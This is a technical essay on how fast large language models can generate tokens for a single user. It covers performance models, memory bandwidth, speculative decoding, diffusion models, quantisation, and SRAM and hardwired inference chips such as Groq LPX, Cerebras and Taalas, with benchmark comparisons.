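The evidence for the higher figure was weak at first. The first version of the study compared its performance model with only one measurement on a real H100, a single large matrix-vector multiplication. The model predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. The study attributed the gap to kernel launches and the GPU's limited ability to fetch data in advance. It also compared the model's predictions with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip. For Llama 3 70B, the model predicted 1,053 tokens a second and the simulation gave 463. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 537 and 342. The revised paper by Davies and colleagues reports an average error of 7.6% for language models running on existing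 hardware, but this can't confirm predictions for systems that spend far less time waiting than existing ones do.

### More bandwidth, and 10,000 tokens a second

The study also estimates how much new kinds of memory would increase speed. HBM4, which Nvidia uses in Rubin, is the successor to HBM3. Under the study's assumptions, stacked DRAM, placed directly on top of the processor, would offer about 8 times the bandwidth of HBM3, and SRAM about 30 times. For Llama 3 405B, HBM4 and stacked DRAM would each roughly double the speed.

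Eight times the bandwidth doesn't speed up a reply more because it shortens only the part of the 1.29 milliseconds spent on reading. The next table assumes that the other 0.5 milliseconds stay the same, and uses Rubin's bandwidth for HBM4.

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Reading (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 776 |
| HBM4 | 19.2 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1,500 |
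| Stacked DRAM | 32 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1,700 |
| SRAM | 120 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1,900 |

Even with infinite memory bandwidth, speed would be limited to 2,000 tokens a second. The SRAM row also doesn't account for memory capacity. Holding a model of this size in SRAM would take far more chips than the other systems need, and the study finds that long contexts make the problem worse. Once memory is this fast, shortening the waits for synchronisation brings larger gains than adding bandwidth. The researchers find substantial improvements from cutting the time for one synchronisation below 2.5 microseconds, and they consider times as low as 0.2 microseconds.

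At 10,000 tokens a second, about 770 times human speed, a model with 126 layers would have 0.1 milliseconds per token, or 0.8 microseconds per layer. Four all-reduces at 0.2 microseconds each would use all of that time, leaving none for reading weights or multiplying. The first version of the study therefore concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens a second requires new algorithms, such as methods that let a model produce more of its output in parallel. In the revised abstract, new algorithms are required only for significant gains beyond 10,000, and in the talk they are needed at 50,000 to 100,000. The threshold depends strongly on the model. One with 30 layers would have over 3 microseconds per layer at 10,000 tokens a second, which is hard but not absurd.

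### What real systems reach

Measurements from 2026 support the view that delays, rather than memory bandwidth, now limit the speed of the fastest replies. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the example of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. A server with eight B200s can read 64 TB a second from memory, and it must read about 21 GB of weights, at 4 bits each, to generate each token. Bandwidth alone would allow 3,047 tokens a second, but GPUs "come nowhere close to this limit" because they launch and synchronise so many separate kernels for each token. SemiAnalysis adds that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, while the delay before the first data arrives from memory hasn't improved.

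Much of the waiting comes from software, though. A program called TileRT combines all the work for a token into one kernel that runs continuously, so the GPU avoids repeated startup delays. On a single B200 server, it generated up to 500 tokens a second with the 8-bit version of GLM-5, about three times as fast as conventional software on a newer rack with 72 GPUs. That is still at most a third of what the bandwidth would allow for 8-bit weights. But the gain came from rewriting software for hardware that customers already had, which is evidence against treating Erdil's startup delays as permanent.

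Nvidia's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* describes a similar improvement. Eight Blackwell GPUs running Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, passed 1,000 tokens a second for one user, and Artificial Analysis confirmed the speed independently. Better software, including speculative decoding, had quadrupled Nvidia's earlier speed on Blackwell. Sankaralingam's ceiling for Maverick on eight chips is 1,300 tokens a second, but the real system's limit is higher, because he assumes chips with half the memory bandwidth of a B200 and doesn't count speculative decoding.

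Results like these come from engineers tuning one model on one machine. In Nvidia's own benchmark of May 2026, four B300s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer and larger model, generated 139 tokens a second for a single request, about 11 times human speed.

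## 2022 to 2026: software that yields more tokens per step

A forward pass normally yields one token, and faster chips only shorten the pass. Since 2022, engineers have found ways to get several tokens from each pass. Most of these methods use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for weights or for other chips.

### Guessing ahead and checking

Speculative decoding relies on a model processing existing text much faster than it generates new text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model processes the whole draft in one pass, computing its own probabilities for every position. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that fails a test based on those probabilities. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) shows a 38-token sentence that took only nine passes of the larger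 model. The method works because even difficult text contains many tokens that a small model can predict.

The test compares p, the large model's probability for a drafted token, with q, the small model's. If p is at least q, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model proposes too rarely, with each token's chance proportional to p − q.

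Suppose that after "Once upon a midnight" the large model gives "dreary" a 60% probability and "clear" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The small model drafts "dreary" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it in three quarters of those cases, so "dreary" appears 60% of the time. In the other quarter, which is 20% of all cases, the software replaces "dreary" with "clear". It also keeps "clear" whenever the small model drafts it, which is another 20%, so "clear" appears 40% of the time. These are exactly the large model's probabilities. The same argument works for any two models, so a bad drafter reduces speed but not quality.

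In practice, the outputs sometimes differ. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports differences even when the software always chose the most probable token. But output length also varied with batch size without speculation, which suggests that rounding differences on the GPU are responsible.

Let a be the average chance that a drafted token passes, and k the number of drafted tokens. Every pass yields at least one token, because the large model supplies either a replacement or, if the whole draft passes, one extra token. A second token requires the first drafted token to pass (probability a), a third requires two to pass (a²), and so on. If each token's chance is independent of the others, the expected yield is

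1 + a + a² + ... + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Longer drafts help less and less, since one early mistake wastes everything after it:

| Acceptance rate | 2 drafted tokens | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | Unlimited draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |

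### Why the real gain is closer to twofold

Drafting also takes time. If a pass of the small model takes c times as long as a pass of the large one, the speedup is the yield divided by 1 + kc. Drafting time had little effect in Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, where c was below 0.05. They measured speedups of 2 to 3 times on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model.

On newer systems c can be much larger, because a model with a tenth of the parameters still has many layers to run in order. Liu and colleagues estimate that c is 0.125 when a 1-billion-parameter model drafts for Llama 3 70B, and 0.375 when a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafts for Qwen3-8B. On school maths problems, the 70B model accepted 75% of the drafted tokens and the 8B model accepted 81%. With three tokens per draft, the formula gives a speedup of 2.0 for the 70B model but only 1.4 for the 8B model, despite its higher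 acceptance rate.

In his 2025 paper for Epoch AI, Erdil assumed an acceptance rate of 0.8, with Llama 3 8B as the drafter. He calculated that the speed of Llama 3.1 405B would double, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and he also estimated a factor of two for large models in general. For Llama 3 70B, his text gives a gain of 66% at a fixed cost per token, but his table of efficient setups shows a gain of 38%, from 69 to 95 tokens a second. The lower figure looks more plausible for this pair because the 8B model is only about 2.7 times as fast as the 70B, so c is about 0.37 and the formula gives a speedup of at most 1.4.

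An acceptance rate of 0.8 can also be optimistic. Erdil found 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, but *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 0.54 for a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Checking a draft adds little time only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, and other users' requests use up that capacity. Liu and colleagues tested EAGLE, which drafts with a small trained add-on to the large model instead of a separate model. On Llama 3.1 8B, its speedup fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch size rose from 1 to 128 requests. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a newer version of EAGLE was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for a single request, but slower at batch sizes above 32.

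The gain from speculative decoding doesn't always shrink as batches grow. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that it fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick but rose for Llama 3.1 8B. Long texts may explain some of the differences between results, because reading many KV caches can keep even a large batch limited by memory bandwidth.

### Predicting several tokens at once

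In multi-token prediction, developers train extra output layers, or a small companion model, to predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions, as in speculative decoding. According to Liu and colleagues, the main model accepts substantially more predictions from layers trained together with it than from layers added afterwards.

Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, measured the effect on a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running on an Nvidia A10G. The companion model proposed two tokens at a time, so each pass could yield at most three, and typically yielded about 2.4 to 2.6. Speed rose from about 97 tokens a second to between 193 and 205, or from 7 to about 15 times human speed. Speed grew by a smaller factor than tokens per pass because each round of drafting and checking took roughly 20% longer than an ordinary pass.

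The method shouldn't reduce quality, and Sah's results don't clearly show a loss. Without multi-token prediction, 177 of 180 answers passed an automatic check, compared with 172 of 180 with it. All the failures came from two of the nine prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. Sah's report has not gone through peer review.

### Writing a whole block at once

Diffusion language models work on a whole block of text at once instead of writing it left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and predicts all 256 positions in each pass. It repeats this until its predictions reach high enough confidence, which takes about 12 passes on average, then starts the next block. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average yield of about 20 tokens per pass. A pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as a pass over one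 token.

DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 with 25 billion parameters, so the two are easy to compare. This table gives their speeds for one request on a single H100, and their scores on tests of competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Model | Tokens a second | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
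| Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction | 303 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing one token at a time | 204 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing in blocks | 1,479 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |

DiffusionGemma runs at about 114 times human speed, nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction, but it scores 19 points lower in mathematics. It loses about 15 of those points when the same retrained weights switch from generating single tokens to generating blocks. One cause is that the model chooses the tokens in each pass independently. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may write "New Angeles" and need another pass to fix it. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter chains of reasoning in block mode, which probably lowers its score too.

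The loss may not be inherent to diffusion. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, scored 91.7 on AIME at about 600 tokens a second in the same comparison. Inception Labs hasn't disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't compare it with an ordinary model of the same size.

A diffusion model is fast only if it needs few passes. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), a small model that wrote 512 tokens in 16 passes was 17 times as fast as an ordinary model of similar size. With 256 passes, it was only 6% faster. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) compares a diffusion model with speculative decoding on the same hardware. With eight passes for 256 tokens, the diffusion model reached 1,800 tokens a second, compared with 1,850 for speculative decoding. Perplexity is lower for text that is easier to predict, and the diffusion model's was worse, at 35.4 compared with 28.9. Running 64 passes improved it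 to 27.5, but at less than a quarter of the speed.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip reads fewer bytes per pass. On Nvidia's small L4 chip, 4-bit weights made a model up to 3.6 times as fast. When many chips share a model, each has less to read, so the saving matters less. Epoch AI calculates that Llama 3 70B can generate 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, so cutting the weight data to a quarter raises the speed by 47%.

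Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, measured how much 4-bit weights reduce a model's quality. A standard 4-bit method lowered Llama 3 70B's score on the programming test HumanEval from 78.7% to 75.0%, and the 8B model's from 61.6% to 53.1%. Rotating the weights mathematically before rounding them raised the scores to 76.2% and 57.9%. They call 4-bit weights nearly lossless, which is more accurate for the 70B model than for the 8B.

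Many systems store the weights in 4 bits but convert them back to 16 for the arithmetic. The activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are harder to shorten. Patel and Singh explain that in larger models a few activations are often around a hundred times bigger than the rest, so simple rounding to 8 bits sharply reduces accuracy.

### Fewer steps inside a pass

Developers can also speed up a model by changing its architecture. Running each layer's attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, as PaLM does, can cut the exchanges between chips from four per layer to two. By Erdil's latency formula, that would make Llama 3 70B 54% faster. Halving the number of layers, and widening them to keep the same number of parameters, would save about as much time.

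Google's engineers measured a much smaller effect, 14%, for PaLM 540B, though their batch was large, so waiting took up less of the time. It is also uncertain how much quality is lost. A feed-forward step that runs beside attention can't use attention's output from the same layer, and a shallower model has fewer steps in which to build on earlier results. A fair test would require training large models that differ only in layout, which is expensive.

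### Which gains multiply with faster hardware

Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction spread both the memory reads and the delays of a pass over several tokens. If a new system halves the time for drafting and checking, and speculation doubles the number of tokens produced per unit of that time, the reply arrives four times as fast. The speedup from layouts that need fewer exchanges between chips multiplies with the speedup from speculation in the same way. Quantisation acts like extra memory bandwidth, so it does little to reduce delays.

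The speedups stop multiplying when the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity. An A100 can do 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With 16-bit weights, each token in a pass needs about one operation per byte read, so the chip can check up to about 156 tokens before arithmetic takes longer than reading. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, each token needs four operations per byte, and the limit drops to 39. Zhang and colleagues hit this limit with a version of EAGLE that checks 60 candidate tokens at once. On an A100 with 16-bit weights, checking them took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, but with 4-bit weights it took 1.8 times as long.

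Short drafts mostly avoid the conflict. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that a standard 4-bit program on Nvidia hardware takes only 5 to 12% longer to process eight tokens than one. Sah's twofold speedup was also on a 4-bit model. Zhang and colleagues put a mid-sized model between the drafter and the 4-bit Llama 3 70B, so that the large model had only a short draft to check. This made the large model 2.78 times as fast, which was 31% faster than with EAGLE alone. *BitNest* (2026) combines the two methods differently, using the first 4 bits of each weight for drafting and all 8 for checking.

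Diffusion uses far more of a chip's spare arithmetic capacity. Each token of DiffusionGemma's output goes through about 12 passes, so it needs roughly 12 times the arithmetic of a token that an ordinary model writes in one pass. From around 32 simultaneous requests, the ordinary Gemma 4 produces more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma. New chips don't always have more spare capacity. Nvidia's Rubin can do fewer 16-bit operations per byte it reads than the H100, though it still has ample capacity for one user's short draft.

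Multiplying all the published gains together would overstate the total speedup, because drafting, diffusion and large batches use the same idle arithmetic capacity. Many headline speeds, such as Nvidia's for Llama 4 Maverick, already include some of these gains.

### Gwern's conjecture

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern lists further speedups, many of them speculative. A model could stop early on easy tokens, or replace written reasoning with a few passes over internal vectors. Developers could merge several layers into one wide layer. Programming languages designed for AI could use very large vocabularies, so that a whole program takes only a few tokens. While a user considers a question, the system could prepare replies to the most likely answers. Gwern guesses that such changes, together with faster and more specialised chips, might cut a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds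 to about 10.

That would be a 150-fold speedup, but it is conjecture. Gwern doesn't estimate the gain from any single item, and several of them, such as pruning and quantisation, would save some of the same work. Shorter programs and terser reasoning would reduce the number of tokens a task needs, so their gains would multiply with any gain in serial speed, provided the shorter output were just as good.

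## 2024 to 2026: chips that keep the model in on-chip memory or in the circuit

Speculative decoding and diffusion make better use of the time a chip spends waiting for its memory. Groq, Cerebras and Taalas have tried to remove that wait. Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in SRAM, the memory on the processor, while Taalas builds the weights into the chip's circuits.

### Fast memory that holds very little

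For each token, a chip running a dense model has to read every weight it holds. If weights fill its memory, the time it takes to read that memory once limits how fast it can generate tokens. Nvidia's Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its 288 GB of HBM. By Nvidia's figures, a Groq 3 chip holds 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB a second, which takes 3.3 microseconds. Cerebras' WSE-3 reads its 44 GB of SRAM in 2.1 microseconds. A Rubin full of weights could therefore generate at most 67 tokens a second, while the memory of either SRAM chip would allow several hundred thousand.

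The drawback is that these chips hold little data. It takes 576 Groq 3 chips to hold as much as one Rubin. An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor. A large model therefore has to be spread over hundreds or thousands of SRAM chips, and exchanging results between them takes time. Faster memory doesn't shorten these exchanges, which is why LIMINAL's method predicts only modest gains from SRAM alone.

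Some inference chips don't make this trade. Microsoft's Maia 200 has 216 GB of HBM and reads it at 7 TB a second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so one full read takes 31 milliseconds. Microsoft advertises the chip's performance per dollar.

### Groq and the Nvidia deal

Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who worked on the TPU, founded Groq. Its earlier chip had 230 MB of SRAM, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needed more than 300 of them. The chips were fast, but *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) argues that, because of their small memory, they produced too few tokens per watt to justify a large installation unless a specific customer wanted one.

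In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Ross and most of his engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), this arrangement avoided a formal merger review. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Groq still runs a cloud service and plans to install the chips that Nvidia now sells.

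The first chip from the deal is the LP30, which Samsung manufactures. It replaced Rubin CPX, an inference chip that Nvidia had designed itself and that would have used cheaper graphics memory. Nvidia puts 256 LP30s in a rack called Groq 3 LPX, which has 128 GB of SRAM and a combined memory bandwidth of about 40 petabytes (40,000 TB) a second.

The links between the rack's chips matter as much as its memory. On most systems, the hardware decides during the run which link each message uses and which chip goes first when two need the same link. Nvidia calls the resulting delay first-bit latency. The delay hardly matters for large messages, but it matters more when chips generate a single user's reply, because the messages they exchange are small.

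Groq's compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the hardware, plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. One chip sends a vector on a certain cycle, and the receiving chip starts using it on the cycle when it arrives, with no request or confirmation. The schedule works only because every operation takes a predictable time. Groq left out caches and the other features that make an ordinary processor's timing vary. SRAM also helps keep timing predictable because, unlike DRAM, it doesn't have to pause regularly to refresh its contents.

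A chip can also start sending its results before a multiplication is finished, as soon as it has calculated 320 bytes of output. Tom's Hardware gives a chip-to-chip latency of 350 nanoseconds. In Erdil's model of GPUs with Nvidia's standard software, just starting an all-reduce took 6.8 microseconds.

### The LPX test

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion parameters. The median speed was 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of context and 3,431, or about 260 times human speed, with 100,000. The longer context didn't slow the system down, so reading the KV cache can't have taken much of the time.

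The test conditions favoured Nvidia. Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, to a private, unreleased Nvidia system. The next-fastest result, 870 tokens a second, came from a public service that other customers were also using. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) suggests that this was a Cerebras system. Artificial Analysis's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it normally tests under concurrent load because this better represents performance in production. The 3,431 figure is good evidence of how fast the hardware can serve one user, but the fourfold lead over the nearest competitor would probably differ under equal conditions. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* gives a similar warning.

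Nvidia's own results for the same model are higher. The median speed on a set of coding questions was 4,767 tokens a second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,520. At the chip conference Hot Chips, Nvidia demonstrated a speed of 10,996 tokens a second, about 850 times human speed, and described that number as self-reported.

### Where 290 microseconds go

At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. With 8-bit weights, Gemma 4 31B takes up 31 GB, enough to fill 62 LP30 chips. How long the chips take to read the weights depends on the layout.

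If each chip holds roughly one layer of the model, a token passes through the chips in turn, and only one chip reads at a time. Reading all 31 GB at 150 TB a second then takes 207 microseconds, and adding chips wouldn't shorten that. If engineers instead divide every layer among all 256 chips, the chips read 121 MB each at the same time, which takes 0.8 microseconds. If eight chips share each layer, reading takes 26 microseconds.

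The arithmetic takes even less time. Each token needs about 62 billion operations, which the whole rack could do in 0.2 microseconds at its rated 8-bit speed.

But dividing the layers means the chips have to exchange and combine their results after each multiplication. If the model has 60 layers (Llama 3 8B has 32 and Llama 3 70B has 80) and each layer needs four exchanges, every token requires 240 exchanges. If each exchange takes a single hop of 350 nanoseconds, they add up to 84 microseconds. With three hops per exchange, the total would be 252 microseconds, which is most of the measured time.

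The speed of 3,431 tokens a second is consistent with either layout. With one layer on each chip, reading the weights would take 207 microseconds and passing results between chips about 20, which fits within the 291 available per token. But Nvidia's description of the system suggests that it split layers across chips, and so does the demonstration at 10,996 tokens a second. That speed leaves 91 microseconds per token, less than half the time the chips would need to read the weights in turn. If each pass produced several tokens, though, a pass could have taken longer than 91 microseconds.

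For a model this small, the short exchanges probably explain more of LPX's advantage over GPUs than the fast memory does. If a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs also divided the 31 GB evenly, each GPU would read its share in about 22 microseconds. But with the startup delays in Erdil's model, 240 all-reduces and 240 multiplications would take 2.6 milliseconds. That would limit the GPUs to about 390 tokens a second with one token per pass, even if their memory were infinitely fast. Better software can raise this limit by shortening the delays, as TileRT did on Blackwell.

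Speculative decoding may also have contributed to LPX's results. Nvidia doesn't say whether it used the technique in these tests, but the difference in speed between them suggests that it did. When the compiler fixes the schedule, each pass should take about as long for code as for any other text. Yet the system was 39% faster on coding questions than in the Artificial Analysis test. Code is often easy to predict, so a small drafting model would guess more of its tokens correctly. Part of the difference could also come from how the two tests count tokens or measure time. If each pass produced two tokens on average, it took about 580 microseconds, and the chips waited for each other much longer than in the estimate above.

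### Cerebras: the wafer as one chip

Cerebras' WSE-3 is a wafer-sized chip of about 46,000 square millimetres, with SRAM distributed among its 900,000 cores. Chipmakers normally throw away defective chips, but the essay *Cerebras* explains that every wafer has defects, so the company designed its chip to bypass faulty cores.

One wafer can hold Gemma 4 31B with 8-bit weights. For larger models, Cerebras (2026) places the first layers on one wafer, the next layers on another, and so on. Only the activations have to travel between wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, so adding wafers makes room for a larger model but doesn't shorten the time spent reading weights. The bandwidth is so high that reading even 1,000 GB of weights this way would take only 48 microseconds. While one wafer works on one user's token, the others can work on tokens for other users.

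Cerebras runs models far more slowly than its memory would allow. Heise online cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of 1,936 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras, or 517 microseconds per token. Even with 16-bit weights, reading the whole model from memory takes only 0.8 microseconds.

Communication within the wafer probably accounts for part of the difference. A square of 900,000 cores is about 950 cores wide. If a signal passes one core per clock cycle and the clock runs at 1 GHz, it needs about a microsecond to cross the wafer. Four crossings in each of 32 layers would add 128 microseconds per token. This is a rough estimate, since engineers can shorten the distances by placing each layer in a small region. Work for other users may take up some of the remaining time.

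In August 2026 Cerebras presented the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that the wafers use the same silicon as the WSE-3 but receive twice as much power, which lets Cerebras raise the clock speed. Cerebras says this can as much as double performance. A faster clock speeds up memory reads, arithmetic and communication on the wafer, while extra memory bandwidth speeds up only the reads. But doubling the power can double the clock speed only if the voltage doesn't have to rise, so the claim needs an independent test.

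The CS-4 still has only 44 GB of SRAM per wafer, or 132 GB per rack, compared with 20.7 TB of HBM in a 72-GPU Rubin rack. Cerebras can't make its chip larger than a wafer, and adding more SRAM would leave less room for cores. It plans to stack DRAM on top of the processor and its SRAM in the CS-6, which is two generations away. This would add much more capacity than extra SRAM could, though at lower bandwidth. Cerebras expects to need less silicon for each processor and to remain the fastest.

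Cerebras is also combining its wafers with GPUs. In July 2026, AMD (2026) and Cerebras announced a service in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and the wafers generate the replies. Processing a prompt mainly needs arithmetic, so it makes poor use of scarce SRAM.

### Taalas: a chip that runs one model

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, makes the weights part of the circuit. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit that always multiplies by the same number doesn't have to fetch that number from memory, and its designers can leave out much of the hardware needed to multiply by other numbers.

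This saves space. The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven per weight, including everything else on the chip. Storing the same weights in ordinary SRAM at 3 bits each would take 144 billion transistors for the memory cells alone. The whole model fits on one 815-square-millimetre chip, so it never has to wait for data from another chip.

Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Heise online got almost 16,000 from the company's public chatbot. CNX Software's article on the HC1 reports that the chatbot displayed speeds of 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. When CNX Software asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot wrote a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. At 17,000 tokens a second, which is about 1,300 times human speed, each token takes 59 microseconds, or 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers.

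The HC1 is almost nine times as fast as Cerebras on the same model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Taalas shortened the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which lowers the quality of the answers. Heise online reported that no independent benchmarks were available yet. Anyone could try the chatbot, which makes the speed credible, but these trials don't show how many people the hardware could serve at that speed.

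The larger problem is that customers can't replace the model once it is built into the chip. They can only adjust the HC1's behaviour with small sets of additional weights, called low-rank adapters, and choose the length of its context. The model was already 19 months old in February 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote about the chip in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. He suspected that Taalas needs a long time to put a new model on a chip, but the company says its automated design process will make this quick. heise online puts the cost of the first product at $30 million.

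In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). This could solve part of the problem if a hardwired chip does work that rarely changes while the GPUs run newer models.

### The fastest speeds compared

The table lists the main speeds for these systems, with one conventional GPU for comparison. Most of the results for small models come from journalists or Artificial Analysis, while those for the largest models come from the companies.

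| System | Model | Context | Tokens a second | Multiple of human speed | Who measured | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 17,000 | 1,300x | Taalas | Not stated |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Short prompts | About 16,000 | 1,200x | Journalists | Public chatbot |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 1,936 | 150x | Artificial Analysis | Not stated |
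| SambaNova | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 916 | 70x | Artificial Analysis | Not stated |
| Groq, earlier chip | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 609 | 47x | Artificial Analysis | Not stated |
| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated | 230 | 18x | Nvidia | Not stated |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 | 3,431 | 260x | Artificial Analysis | One request at a time, private system |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 10,000 | 3,382 | 260x | Artificial Analysis | Private system |
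| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | Coding questions | 4,767 | 370x | Nvidia | Not stated |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | Not stated | 10,996 | 850x | Nvidia | Not stated |
| Fastest public service, probably Cerebras | Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 | 870 | 67x | Artificial Analysis | Shared with other customers |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, size undisclosed | Not stated | Over 1,000 | 77x | OpenAI | Not stated |
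| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion parameters | Not stated | 981 | 75x | Cerebras | Not stated |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | Not stated | Up to 750 | 58x | OpenAI | Limited preview |

### Models of frontier size

OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028. The first product of the agreement was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of OpenAI's programming model. In August, OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is 58 times human speed and up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies that the standard service runs at about 54 tokens a second.

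According to Cerebras, the fast version has the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. If so, customers no longer have to use a smaller model to get hundreds of tokens a second. But 750 is a maximum, and both companies benefit from advertising it. At launch, only selected customers could use the service.

*Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, an open model of comparable size. That is 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU service. The article is a secondhand account of the company's announcement, so it is weaker evidence than the Gemma test, but it suggests that OpenAI's result is not peculiar to one model.

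Memory bandwidth is unlikely to be what limits GPT-5.6 Sol to 750 tokens a second. If the model has a trillion 8-bit weights, they would fill 23 wafers. If the chips read every weight for each token, one wafer after another, the reading would take 48 microseconds. Passing the activations between wafers would add about 46 microseconds, at the 2 microseconds Cerebras gives for the links between CS-4 wafers. The total, 94 microseconds, is 7% of the 1,333 that each token takes. The real model may be larger or smaller, but it would have to be many times larger for reading and transfers to take most of the time.

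Cerebras expects its next system, the CS-5, to run large frontier models at 5,000 tokens a second in 2027, and smaller ones at 10,000. At 5,000 tokens a second, each token takes 200 microseconds. For the same hypothetical model, the CS-4's memory and links would take about 70 microseconds, leaving 130 for everything else, which now takes more than 1,200. Speculative decoding would make the target easier to reach, because a pass that yielded three tokens could take 600 microseconds. Cerebras has not shown that it can reach the target, but the known limits of its memory don't rule it out.

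Nvidia hasn't published a measured speed for a frontier-sized model on LPX. Storing a trillion 8-bit weights would take 2,000 LP30 chips, or about eight racks, before counting the KV cache. Nvidia's 4-bit format would halve that number, but the LP30 doesn't support it. According to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026), a successor called the LP35 will.

For such models, Nvidia proposes splitting the work between LPX and a Rubin rack. In one arrangement, the Rubin GPUs keep the KV cache in their HBM and calculate attention, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward networks. This saves SRAM, but the two racks must exchange data for every layer with full attention. If a model had 60 such layers and each round trip took 5 microseconds, the exchanges alone would take 300 microseconds per token and limit the speed to about 3,300 tokens a second. In another arrangement,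 the Groq chips run a small model that drafts tokens, and the GPUs check them. Only the drafts need to travel between racks, but the large model still runs at the speed of the GPUs.

Nvidia estimates that these arrangements run a model with 2 trillion parameters three to five times as fast as Rubin alone does. ServeTheHome notes that total throughput becomes less efficient as more work moves to the Groq chips. Nvidia is aiming for 1,500 tokens a second or more for agents that communicate with each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*. That is about 115 times human speed, but far below the rack's results with Gemma.

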